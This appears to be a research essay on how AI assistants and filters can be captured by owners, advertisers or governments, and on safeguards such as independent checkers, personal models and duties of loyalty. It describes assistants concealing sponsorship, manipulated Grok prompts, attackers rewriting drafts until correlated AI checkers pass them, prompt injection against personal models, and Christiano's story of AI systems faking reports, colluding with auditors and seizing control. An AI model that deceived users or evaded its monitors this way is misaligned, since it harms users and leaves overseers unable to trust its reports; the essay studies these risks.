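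In another test by the same team, the user was in financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest. OpenAI's two models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. Comparing prices would not protect a user who should not borrow from any payday lender.

Maier and colleagues also show how easily an audit can go wrong. Their first attempt found sponsored recommendations in only 4.7% of trials, whereas the original study implied about 65%. The AI model that graded the replies had run out of space before producing a grade, and their program recorded each missing grade as "unclear". A regulator who made this mistake would have concluded that the assistants rarely made sponsored recommendations.

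### Grok's instructions

The best public record of an owner's instructions reaching users comes from Grok, the assistant that many people on X use to check whether posts are true. Elon Musk's company xAI built Grok and controlled both it and X at the time. The table lists the main incidents of 2025.

| When | What happened | Explanation from xAI or Musk | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Grok's hidden instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee made the change without approval, and the company reversed it | By the employee; management denied approving it |
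| May | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects | Someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt | By whoever made the change, whom xAI didn't name |
| Early July | Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | A code update, live for 16 hours, led it to echo extremist posts by users | Apparently not, though xAI had chosen the instructions behind it |
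| July | Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering some contested questions | The model had inferred that it should match its company's views | Apparently not |
| July | Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and a day later named low birth rates | Musk called the first answer "idiotic" and promised to fix it | Yes, and openly |

The last change is the clearest example of an owner redirecting an assistant, and it caused the least outrage. Musk announced it publicly, so users who saw the announcement could take it into account. Most people who asked Grok the question the following week would not have known that its answer had changed or why.

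Musk's control had limits. The New York Times put a set of political questions to different versions of Grok and found that by mid-July the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. An owner who wants a precise slant may need more than a few lines of instructions.

In February and May, according to xAI, one person was able to change what Grok told millions of users. People noticed within a day or so because they could get Grok to reveal its instructions, or because it was discussing South Africa in replies to posts about baseball. An instruction to be slightly more favorable to one company in answers about that company would not have stood out this way.

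After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised stricter review of changes and round-the-clock monitoring. In July, the published prompts let outsiders see that Grok had been told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. But readers still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and a prompt doesn't show what the model learned in training. Grok 4, for example, looked up Musk's opinions, though researchers who read its prompt found no instruction to do so.

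### Legal orders and political pressure

Governments can impose rules on every provider in a country at once. China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. To test for this, a 2024 technical standard requires each provider to compile at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and at least 500 on subjects such as China's political system and history that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and may refuse no more than 5% of the second.

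The requirement to answer may matter more than the requirement to refuse. Users can tell from a refusal that something is off limits, but a fluent answer that leaves out what the government dislikes looks complete. The policy is deliberate and its general terms are public, but a user who asks about a particular event can't see what the rules removed from the answer.

In the United States, the government has pressured AI developers mostly through purchasing and investigations. An executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. Part of the order works against capture, since it discourages developers from secretly building partisan judgements into a model and lets them show compliance by disclosing prompts and test results. Critics replied that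 a government that decides what counts as neutral is imposing its own views. The order covers only what agencies buy, but it could also affect other users, because a company may find it cheaper to train one model for everybody.

The same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He presented the demand as consumer protection against deceptive answers, while critics considered it an attempt to punish an opinion. Such a demand can influence a company even if no court would uphold it, because the company can avoid the next one by making its model more cautious about the politician involved.

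Secret government orders are the hardest for users to take into account. In early 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups, under a law that forbids companies to reveal such orders. The public learned of the order through a leak. Apple then stopped offering its strongest backup encryption in Britain, so customers knew they had lost it. If Apple had complied secretly, customers would have kept trusting a protection that no longer worked as described. The order concerned encryption, but a similar law could force an AI provider to let messages from the police through its scam filter.

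### Collusion and honest certification

Economists studied the bribery of supervisors long before AI. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole described an owner who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence the owner would want, and can hide it but not forge it. If reporting the evidence would cost the worker 300, the worker will pay up to 300 to keep it hidden. To get an honest report, the owner must either promise the supervisor at least 300 for the evidence or change the worker's contract so that the worker has less to lose from it. Preventing collusion therefore costs the owner something even if nobody offers a bribe.

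With an AI intermediary, the user corresponds to the owner, the provider to the supervisor, and the seller of a bad fund to the worker with something to hide. The tested models behaved somewhat like Tirole's supervisor, since they concealed sponsorship but didn't misstate facts. But the user is in a much weaker position than Tirole's owner. Users pay the provider a flat fee or nothing, and can't offer 300 for a warning about a fund they don't know is bad. Paying for warnings would also backfire, because an AI can invent them, and a provider paid for each one would produce many false alarms.

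Roland Strausz's *Honest certification and the threat of capture* (2005) examines when reputation is enough to keep a certifier honest. Producers pay the certifier to tell buyers how good their products are, and a producer of bad goods can offer a bribe for a favourable certificate. Buyers who discover a false certificate stop believing the certifier, which then loses its future fees. The certifier therefore stays honest only if those fees are large enough to outweigh the bribe. Strausz concludes that honest certification requires high prices, possibly higher than a monopolist would otherwise charge, and that one large certifier can more easily stay honest than several small ones because it has more future fees to lose.

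A company that offers a free assistant has little fee revenue to lose from a scandal. In August OpenAI reported annualized ad revenue of $1 billion and more than a billion weekly users, which is less than $1 per user per year. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI is aiming for $100 billion a year in ad revenue by 2030, or about $83 for each of its current 1.2 billion weekly users. Reaching that target would give OpenAI far more to lose from a scandal, but the money would come from companies that want to influence what users buy.

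### When honesty pays

The earlier comparison of a captor's gain with the expected cost of discovery assumed that discovery always costs the captor its future business. In practice, some users find out and stay. Let b be the payment for betraying one user, V the future profit from that user, d the chance that the user discovers the betrayal, and s the chance that a user who discovers it leaves. A provider that cares only about profit stays honest if

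s × d × V ≥ b

Suppose a user brings in a profit of 9 a year, worth about 90 today at a discount rate of 10%, and discovers one betrayal in 20. If everyone who discovers a betrayal leaves, each betrayal loses the provider an average of 0.05 × 90 = 4.50, so the provider profits from betraying a user for any payment above that. If only one in five leaves, the average loss is 0.90. A 1% commission on a pension transfer of 30,000 is 300, far more than either loss.

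Earlier evidence suggests that both d and s are often low. Users rarely learn of misses, most of the book buyers noticed no bias, and daily chatbot users kept using them after serious failures. Reliance also raises V, because a user who brings every decision to an assistant is worth more to its owner. If V doubles to 180 while s falls from 1 to 0.2, the limit still drops from 4.50 to 1.80.

Competition has mixed effects for the same reason. It cuts profits, which by Strausz's argument weakens the incentive to be honest, but it also gives users an alternative. If a rival reduces V from 90 to 30 and raises s from 0.2 to 0.8, the limit rises from 0.90 to 1.20. Strausz's model omits this benefit because its buyers always leave a certifier they have caught cheating.

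### What the condition leaves out

Cheating one user can also damage a provider's reputation with others. Suppose a service has 100 million users, and one discovery in 100,000 becomes a national story that drives away 1% of them, costing the provider 90 million. Cheating one person has a 0.05 ÷ 100,000 chance of causing such a story, which adds an expected loss of 45 and raises the limit from 0.90 to about 46.

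This protection almost disappears if the provider cheats everyone. The story is then practically certain, but it still costs the provider 90 million, which is only 0.90 for each user cheated. Adding the 0.90 from users who leave on their own brings the limit to 1.80. A scandal on that scale might well drive away 10% of users instead of 1%, which would raise the limit to about 10. Either way, reputation does little to deter a provider from slanting everyone's advice, even if the slant is sure to be exposed. The Practice Fusion alert was a betrayal of this kind, and the company was paid less than half a cent each time it appeared.

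Liability adds a penalty that doesn't depend on users leaving. If F is the penalty for each betrayal that comes to light, the condition becomes d × (s × V + F) ≥ b. With d = 0.05 and s = 0.2, deterring the 300 commission requires a penalty of nearly 6,000. Making the provider repay the commission would be far too small a penalty, because 19 cases in 20 stay hidden. For example, in 2024 the antivirus company Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million after the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of selling users' browsing data while promising to shield them from tracking. Wu and colleagues suggest that undisclosed sponsorship in a chatbot could break the same US rules on deception. According to *Monetizing Intelligence*, Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their ads and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors.

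Employees can expose what users would never find. If 30 people know about a scheme and each has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 45%. A large advertising deal needs sales staff, engineers and lawyers, so it is fairly likely to leak. Adding a line to a system prompt may take only one person. If a slant comes from a training target, there may be no secret to reveal, because staff may only know that the new version earns more.

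Professional norms work earlier, by making people unwilling to take part. Workshop Digital's *What You Need To Know About ChatGPT Ads* (2026) recounts that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned and criticised the company in The New York Times. Medicine backs up its norms with licences that a doctor can lose, but AI companies have nothing comparable. An executive's personal dislike of advertising, such as Altman's, can give way within two years.

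Governments change the calculation most. A provider that refuses a legal order may lose all its business in the country, which makes b equal to V for every user there. The condition then requires s × d to be 1, meaning that every user discovers the betrayal and leaves. A provider that cares only about profits in that country will always comply. Others might refuse because of their principles or their reputation elsewhere, as Google did in 2010 when it stopped censoring its Chinese search results and gave up most of its search business there. Google could afford this because China brought in only a small part of its revenue. A company would find it much harder to leave its largest market over a similar order.

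## Using AI intermediaries to check one another

A user who doubts one intermediary can consult another, as one of the heavy users in South Korea did by going from ChatGPT to Grok for a second opinion. The second system may detect a threat that the first one missed, and a captor would find it harder to keep both from reporting a threat. The second system adds less if it misses the same threats as the first.

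### Two checkers on paper

Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of threats, and the user treats a message as dangerous if either of them warns. If their misses are independent, both miss the same threat 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If the misses have a correlation of r, and p is each checker's miss rate, then

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 5% of threats and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both miss the same threat 3.1% of the time (0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475). Out of 1,000 threats, one checker lets through 50, two independent checkers let through 2 or 3, and two correlated checkers let through 31.

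The second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, and the correlated pair's false alarms are as correlated as its misses, the independent pair flags 9.75% of harmless messages and the correlated pair flags 6.9%. Correlation reduces the extra threats caught and the extra false alarms by the same proportion, so the second checker is less useful, but the ratio of threats caught to false alarms it adds is unchanged. The danger is that a user who wrongly assumes independence underestimates the remaining risk by a factor of 12.

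These figures also assume that the attacker sends only one message. An attacker who can test drafts can keep rewriting until one passes. If each draft has the odds of passing given above, this takes an average of 20 drafts against one checker, 32 against the correlated pair and 400 against the independent pair. An AI can easily write 400 drafts, so even independent checkers need some way to limit or notice repeated attempts.

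### How often different models err together

A correlation of 0.6 is close to what researchers have measured. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers to a prompt. Each model matched the reference choice 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than the average judge. On a second set of questions, the vote did slightly worse than the average judge (68% against 71%).

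Part of that correlation may come from mistakes in the reference choices. If 3% of them were wrong, three good judges would all be marked wrong on nearly all of those. At the accuracy the judges achieved, this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.3. The true correlation could therefore be well below 0.56, though it is unlikely to be near zero.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checkers on 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Combining one AI judge with 174 fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than the judge did, but together they missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected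 from independent errors.

This suggests pairing an AI model with something that works differently, such as Android's check of whether a bank is really calling. But the second checker also has to be competent. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions that they did not cover, involving cloud systems and similar infrastructure. Also, nobody in the study was trying to get past the checkers, and an attacker who knows the rules can word an action so that none of them matches.

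Testing checkers one at a time can mislead a buyer. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule set missed a fifth fewer threats on its own. But when it was used with three AI judges, the new rules caught nothing that the judges hadn't already stopped. A vendor could truthfully advertise the improvement to customers who would gain nothing from it.

Adding more AI judges soon stops helping. For n judges with an average error correlation of r, a common estimate of how many independent judges they are worth is

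effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The task was to decide how two sentences relate logically, and the answer most of 100 people chose was counted as correct, so some answers counted as wrong may have been defensible.

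Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed repeated answers to graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

More accurate AI intermediaries may still miss one another's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they chose the same wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend. It also found that AI judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and a more capable model from another company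 as 67% correct. An AI auditor may therefore be most lenient towards intermediaries that make mistakes similar to its own.

Still, checkers whose errors are correlated can be worth having. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs and a million test inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. But letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Voting helps scam filters less, because a well-written scam is hard for every filter, whereas bugs are often peculiar to one program.

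The right remedy depends on why the judges' errors are correlated. Between 32% and 62% of their excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty, came from actions that were hard for every checker. Using a judge from a new supplier won't help much with those.

### Shared suppliers, data and models

Choosing another brand doesn't guarantee a different model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the AI company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

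That is an extreme case, but models from separate companies still often make the same mistakes. On two leaderboards, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% and 60% of the time, compared with 13% and 33% for random guesses. Having the same maker was associated with only 7 and 2 percentage points more agreement, so most of the overlap must have other causes, probably similar training data and methods.

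Shared data also lets an attacker reach several checkers at once. Developers who collect the same public web pages can all take in the same planted text, and a secret loyalty in one base model could survive in every product built on it. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for layered AI safeguards, identifies shared infrastructure and shared policy categories as other reasons layers fail together.

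A user may not know which model is answering, so someone who pays for two different checkers could get the same model twice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges but received the older Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. Most of these substitutions appeared only in a technical field that an ordinary user would never see.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) propose a way to find pairs of models that are less likely to fail together, using only the models' answers. They measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, after correcting for how often each character appears. Across 38 models, the pairs rated most different had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs rated most alike. Comparing the meanings of the answers did not reveal this difference.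 The relationship is modest, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether choosing pairs this way leads to better decisions. They reached 29 of the 38 models through a single service, OpenRouter, so even models that fail differently may depend on the same company to deliver their answers.

Using the same supplier for an AI and its checker does less harm when the cause of a failure affects only one of them. In the warden experiment, Google made both the hostile adviser and the warden, yet the warden more than halved the adviser's success. The adviser was hostile because of instructions that only it had received.

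### The CrowdStrike outage

A *common-mode failure* occurs when one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused one by sending new detection rules to its program that watches business computers for attacks. The rules crashed Windows, and Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected.

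CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got past the company's checks. One of the new rules used 21 pieces of information about an event, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of its data and crashed.

Developers had tested this part of the product by hand, with automated cases and under stress. But the tests accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it. A separate validator then passed the new rules because it compared them with a definition file that made the same mistake of setting the number of values at 21. The company also had no staged rollout for these updates, which could have exposed the fault on a few machines first.

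The CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1% of all Windows machines. But *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disrupted services at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. Worldwide market share is a poor predictor of how much disruption a failure will cause if the customers run essential services.

This was an accident, not capture. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), the company released the update "as part of regular operations", and nothing suggests that anyone arranged the fault or meant to profit from it. The faulty rules used ordinary pattern matching and were separate from the product's AI models. Users noticed the fault within minutes because their computers stopped working. An update that made the software ignore one particular intruder could have passed the same checks, and it would not have crashed the computers and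 alerted users.

In the CrowdStrike outage, a second security product on the same computer wouldn't have helped, because the crash took down the whole machine. To keep running, a hospital needed computers without CrowdStrike's software or a way to work on paper.

### Christiano's story

CrowdStrike's engineers could understand what had gone wrong and add the missing checks. In Christiano's story *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), a society keeps adding checks until people can no longer understand them. "Outer alignment" is the problem of rewarding an AI for what people really want, and the AI systems in the story do what their training rewards. Christiano's debate with Dai took place in the comments below the story.

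The story begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories, design robots, manage investments and help to plan wars. People soon lose the ability to judge a factory design or an investment argument on its merits, so they judge by results. They can see that their accounts are growing, that customers like the products and that their cities survive the war games.

The next examples are frauds. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, defending drones let the enemy take a city, and they corrupt its outgoing communications so that everything looks fine from outside.

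People fix these problems fairly easily. They penalise an adviser if a gain later turns out to be fraudulent, correct the audits, and check on the city by satellite. They audit the auditors, put cameras in the auditors' offices, and add a hundred more cameras in case someone tampers with one. The AI systems learn that a report must look good today and that nothing may look suspicious next year. These fixes work for a long time. When criminals begin to use drones for theft and kidnapping, new rules and surveillance make the attacks traceable, and people are safe.

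But as AI systems build and maintain more of this protection, people understand less of it. People can tell the treaties work because nobody is dying, but they don't know what the treaties do. They could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would fall behind its military rivals. By now, the systems that would report a problem have learned to ensure that no problem is ever reported. While people could still follow events, the most reliable way to do that was to prevent problems.

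Warnings gradually lose their meaning. At first, watchdog systems explain real dangers and people act on the warnings, but later nobody can tell a real danger from an invented one. Ordinary auditors investigate each alarm and find no problem, while auditors trained to be more sceptical always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in a way people would understand. The two groups make opposite errors, but people learn nothing from either. An alarm that sounds 99% of the time whether or not there is danger should not change anyone's mind, and neither should an equally constant reassurance. Checkers therefore need to respond to the facts as well as make different mistakes from one another.

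In the end, the checks meant to detect problems fail, and no report shows it. AI systems take over the sensors and data centres, give themselves favourable data forever, and stop or kill the people who would intervene.

Christiano's story, which he did not present as a forecast, makes alignment somewhat harder than he expects, society more competent, and the outcome worse, perhaps at the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. It assumes that AI systems pursue the goals their training rewards, and that they are too useful for a competitive country to do without. The world goes from "kind of weird" to extremely rapid change in about three years, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought a much slower transition would be significantly less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems. He also left out the large alignment effort that AI assistants would probably be helping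 with. He doubted that society would be this competent, and thought that open fraud and theft by AI might much earlier overwhelm the institutions that correct such things.

The middle of the story is more relevant to AI intermediaries than the ending. Everyone rewards the auditors for the absence of complaints, so nobody has to capture them. A company does the same on a small scale when it judges its scam filter by how rarely customers report a problem, even though most users never discover that the filter missed a scam.

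### Where a chain of checkers can end

When AI intermediaries audit one another, the user still has to trust whichever one checks last. If the user hears only from the last one, an attacker needs to capture only that checker. The chain of checks therefore has to end in something the user can rely on without another AI vouching for it.

Majik, the Pixel owner, ended his checks by looking for the charge in his bank's app. But the app ran on the phone that had given the warning, so anyone who controlled the phone could have faked both the warning and what the app showed. Ringing the bank from another phone would have been a more independent check. Direct observation works well when people can understand what they see, but is little use when they can't. In Christiano's story, investigators take a factory apart and find only incomprehensible machines. Observation also fails when the threat has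 already changed the observer's judgement. Someone won over by a manipulative argument can reread it carefully and still find it sound.

Users can check physical outcomes without understanding the system. A captor will struggle to hide missing money for long from someone who keeps their own records. But users see outcomes only after the harm is done, so this check works well for a filter that handles small frauds every week and poorly for an adviser that betrays its user once, over a pension. The society in the story watched outcomes throughout, and they were good until it was too late.

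A machine-checked proof can settle a question in advance, such as whether an agent's payment software could ever send money without the user's approval. A small program checks every step of the proof against fixed rules. People can inspect this program, so they don't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof. But the proof covers only what someone thought to specify. A proof that CrowdStrike's new rules matched the definition file would have succeeded, because the file contained the mistake. Ron and colleagues likewise traced many of their programs' shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Nobody knows how to specify that a message does not manipulate its reader.

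The last option is to rely on someone who gains from exposing a failure, such as a competitor or an insurer that pays for the losses. A commenter on Christiano's story asked why no security AI would earn a reward by revealing the plan to seize the cameras. Christiano agreed that people would train systems to explain such risks if the explanations made sense to them. But his story involves plans that don't look clearly bad to people even after someone points out the pitfalls, so a rival helps only if somebody can follow the evidence.

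Rivals also gain from false accusations. Penalising them would discourage constant alarms, but only where an observation, outcome or proof eventually shows which accusations were false. A secret government order binding every provider in a country can silence all the rivals at once.

Several of these end points work against bank fraud, because the customer can read the account, the loss is measurable, and the bank may have to refund it. Observation, outcomes and proof all fail against a gradual slant in an assistant's moral or political advice, so the only remaining check is a rival's assistant. It could object, but the user would then have to decide which of the two was right.

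## Ways to keep an intermediary loyal and replaceable

A user would find it easier to choose between two assistants that disagree if one of them clearly worked only for that user. Several safeguards are meant to ensure this through ownership, law or inspection. Others make sure the user can leave the intermediary or manage without it if someone captures it anyway.

### A model trained on one person

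*Guardian Angels* (Gwern Branwen, 2026) proposes an AI that would learn to imitate one person's values, preferences and personality, then screen messages and do work for that person. Branwen describes a great-aunt who got so many scam calls that she no longer trusted herself on the phone, and whose daughter screened everything. Branwen expects to be in the great-aunt's position within a few years, and wants an AI to fill the daughter's role.

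A guardian angel would keep training on the user's emails, chats and corrections, so that what it learned became part of the model rather than being stored as notes. Comparing several differently trained copies would show how sure the system was of what the user wanted. When it was unsure, it would ask the user and train on the answer. Branwen wants the questions to dwindle to a few hard ones a day.

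Branwen argues that prompt injection would be much harder against a model that acts for one particular person. Developers build a general assistant to serve anybody, and some user might reasonably ask it to email a file of passwords to Russia. A model acting for a person who has never wanted any such thing would treat the instruction much as that person treats a phishing email. The design should also prevent the model's owners from steering the user, since one of its principles is that only the user's own aims may do so.

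The protection would be expensive. Branwen suggests designing for a cost of more than $1,000 a month and estimates that constant training at least triples the cost of running a model. High fees do give a provider more reason to stay honest. By the honesty condition given earlier, a provider that makes $3,000 a year from a user has over 300 times as much to lose as one that makes $9. The essay reports no results. Branwen planned a first prototype for summer 2026, using about a gigabyte of personal writing and chat logs, and has founded a company to develop the idea.

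One commenter on *Guardian Angels* doubted the defence against prompt injection. The commenter argued that any persona is a thin layer over a model that continues whatever text it sees, so attackers would adapt. For example, they might pose as a new source of information about the user's preferences. Constant training could make this worse, because a model that learns from what it reads may keep the effects of a successful attack.

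Another commenter questioned the claim that a copy of the user is by definition the user's ally, because many of a person's preferences are about themselves and a copy that wants its own success may treat the original as a rival. Branwen wants the model to produce what the user would produce, but better. The commenter replied that improving the model without corrupting its values is most of the alignment problem.

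An AI that faithfully copies its user could also be a poor adviser. Someone who had fine-tuned models to match their own behaviour found the results extremely biased, and saw no way to separate sharing a user's goals from flattering the user. Another person had reduced flattery by telling the model exactly where to challenge them, but doubted that most people know their blind spots well enough to do this. The great-aunt's daughter was useful because she was a different person. An accurate copy of the great-aunt would add little as a check, since it would fall for the same calls she would.

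A person's desires can also conflict. A commenter asked whether the angel should find better odds for someone addicted to sports betting or help her stop. Someone thinking of ending a marriage may want help to stay one month and help to leave the next. Branwen's general answer is to ask the user, but the gambler will probably answer differently on Saturday night and Monday morning, so whoever decides when to ask can strongly influence the answer. One supporter suggested that companies could build in firm limits, but that would hand the decision back to the company.

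Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a more modest version, in which guardian angels flag choices that users may seriously regret and help them think. It warns of similar tools, "fallen angels", that constrain or manipulate people instead. The gambler could ignore a flag, so a mistaken or captured angel that only advises her would do less harm than one that acts for her.

Several commenters feared that even a successful angel would leave its user with less and less to do. Supporters replied that users can choose which tasks to hand over, much as programmers choose how closely to follow a coding agent. But people can lose skills without choosing to, and Branwen's design deliberately reduces how often the user has to think about routine matters.

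The most useful suggestion in the discussion may be to build several narrow agents instead of one complete copy, so that anyone who captured one would gain much less. A legal agent would hold a limited power of attorney and only the papers for one case. A shopping agent could buy things but not agree to a settlement.

Thieves who stole a complete copy of a user could test thousands of messages on it and send the user only the most effective one. *Screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user*, a reply to Branwen, proposes testing personal models on recorded browsing sessions, for instance by having them predict which of ten tweets the user would choose. A high score would show that the model predicts its user well, an ability that a manipulator needs as much as a loyal adviser does.

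### What a self-run model gives up

A user who wants control over the model itself usually needs one with *open weights*, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are now only a few months behind closed models. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese report on figures by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, the best open model on 3 December 2026 was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose general score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

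Other measures give larger gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average gap at four months in May, and at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests but 4 to 6 on public ones, so published scores probably understate the gap.

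These comparisons mostly involve models too large to run at home. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports figures from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models. The top model scored about 63 on an index, while the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points lower and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points lower. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics processor match the leading ones within a year.

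A lag of a few months probably matters little for screening ordinary persuasion, since weak wardens protected simulated users almost as well as strong ones. It matters more when someone attacks the software itself. Epoch AI reported in October that an open-weight model had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Anyone who runs a server at home has to install such fixes quickly. Branwen advises against home servers anyway, because of thieves, relatives, unreliable connections and most people's dislike of maintaining computers.

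Running the model oneself blocks an owner's easiest methods. Once the user has downloaded the model, nobody can add a hidden instruction, sell a recommendation or swap the model, and a government would have to approach users one by one. But the download includes whatever the developer trained into the model, perhaps even a secret loyalty. Users who distrust Chinese developers also have to accept a model further behind the closed ones. By Raschka's figures, the Chinese model K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when it came out, while Amazon's Ergo, an American open model, was 175 days behind.

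### Agents that represent their users

Few people will ever run their own model. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) want companies to offer *agent advocates*, which act only for the user, as a lawyer acts for a client. They expect the default to be *platform agents*, which serve a company that profits from standing between users and sellers. An Airbnb guest can now arrange a second stay directly with the host. Someone who lets a platform agent make every booking has fewer chances to bypass the platform, and the agent becomes harder to leave as it learns more about its user.

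Their proposals depend heavily on governments. Governments would fund capable models and computing power that no platform owns, because access to the best open models now depends on technology executives or, for Chinese models, on the Communist Party's leadership. Competition authorities would stop platforms from shutting out users' agents. Platforms could well try this. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Agents would also carry credentials that list their abilities, identify who is responsible for them and perhaps certify a duty of loyalty. Clearinghouses would secure transactions between agents, watch for fraud and collusion, and let victims seek redress.

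Kapoor and colleagues consider the objections that many users may prefer platform agents for their convenience, and that ensuring any AI agent is loyal is an unsolved technical problem. A company that starts with loyal agents may also give up that loyalty for the same profits that tempt the platforms. They reply that agents can work across many services at once, which weakens the network effects that defeated the platforms' earlier rivals. This could help a loyal agent win customers, but it doesn't explain why the agent's owner would stay loyal to them afterwards.

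The clearinghouses also carry a risk, because a body that can stop transactions between agents is an obvious target for government pressure. That risk remains even if, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, each clearinghouse's narrow job keeps it from becoming a new platform.

### Making senders pay for harm

Another approach is to make attacks on the intermediary more expensive, without changing the intermediary itself. In his debate with Dai, Christiano imagined that people who wanted him to read their messages would normally put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. The intermediary would then not have to catch every manipulative message in advance, because attackers would lose money even if it detected the harm only afterwards, or only occasionally.

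Suppose a fraud succeeds once in 50,000 messages and brings in $1,000, an average of 2 cents per message. If senders must put down a $1 deposit with each message and fraudsters lose it 5% of the time, each message costs them an average of 5 cents and the fraud loses money. An honest sender who wrongly loses one deposit in 1,000 pays an average of a tenth of a cent per message.

A carefully researched attack on one person is much harder to deter. A message with a one-in-50 chance of stealing a $30,000 pension is worth $600 to the thief, so the deposit would have to exceed $12,000, which hardly any honest stranger could afford.

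Deposits also require someone to rule on what counts as harm. A court or arbiter can judge a false claim about a fund fairly easily. Dai's attacker, who argues for a moral theory, would probably get the deposit back, because nobody could show that the argument was wrong. If the user's own AI made the ruling, its owner could profit by confiscating deposits from honest senders.

### Duties of loyalty and disclosure

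Lawyers and trustees owe their clients a *duty of loyalty*, which requires them to put the client's interests ahead of their own. A similar duty for AI providers would forbid them to take secret commissions for steering users. In the honesty condition, this duty would raise the penalty for each discovered betrayal.

Rules of this kind have changed financial advice. When the US Department of Labor moved to make brokers put retirement savers' interests first, sales of high-fee variable annuities fell by 52%, according to the economists Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang. A court struck the rule down in 2018. Regulators can read an annuity's fees in its contract, but they have nothing as definite to check when a chatbot's advice is slightly slanted. The duty also gives little guidance when a user's own desires conflict, and a lawful government order would normally override it.

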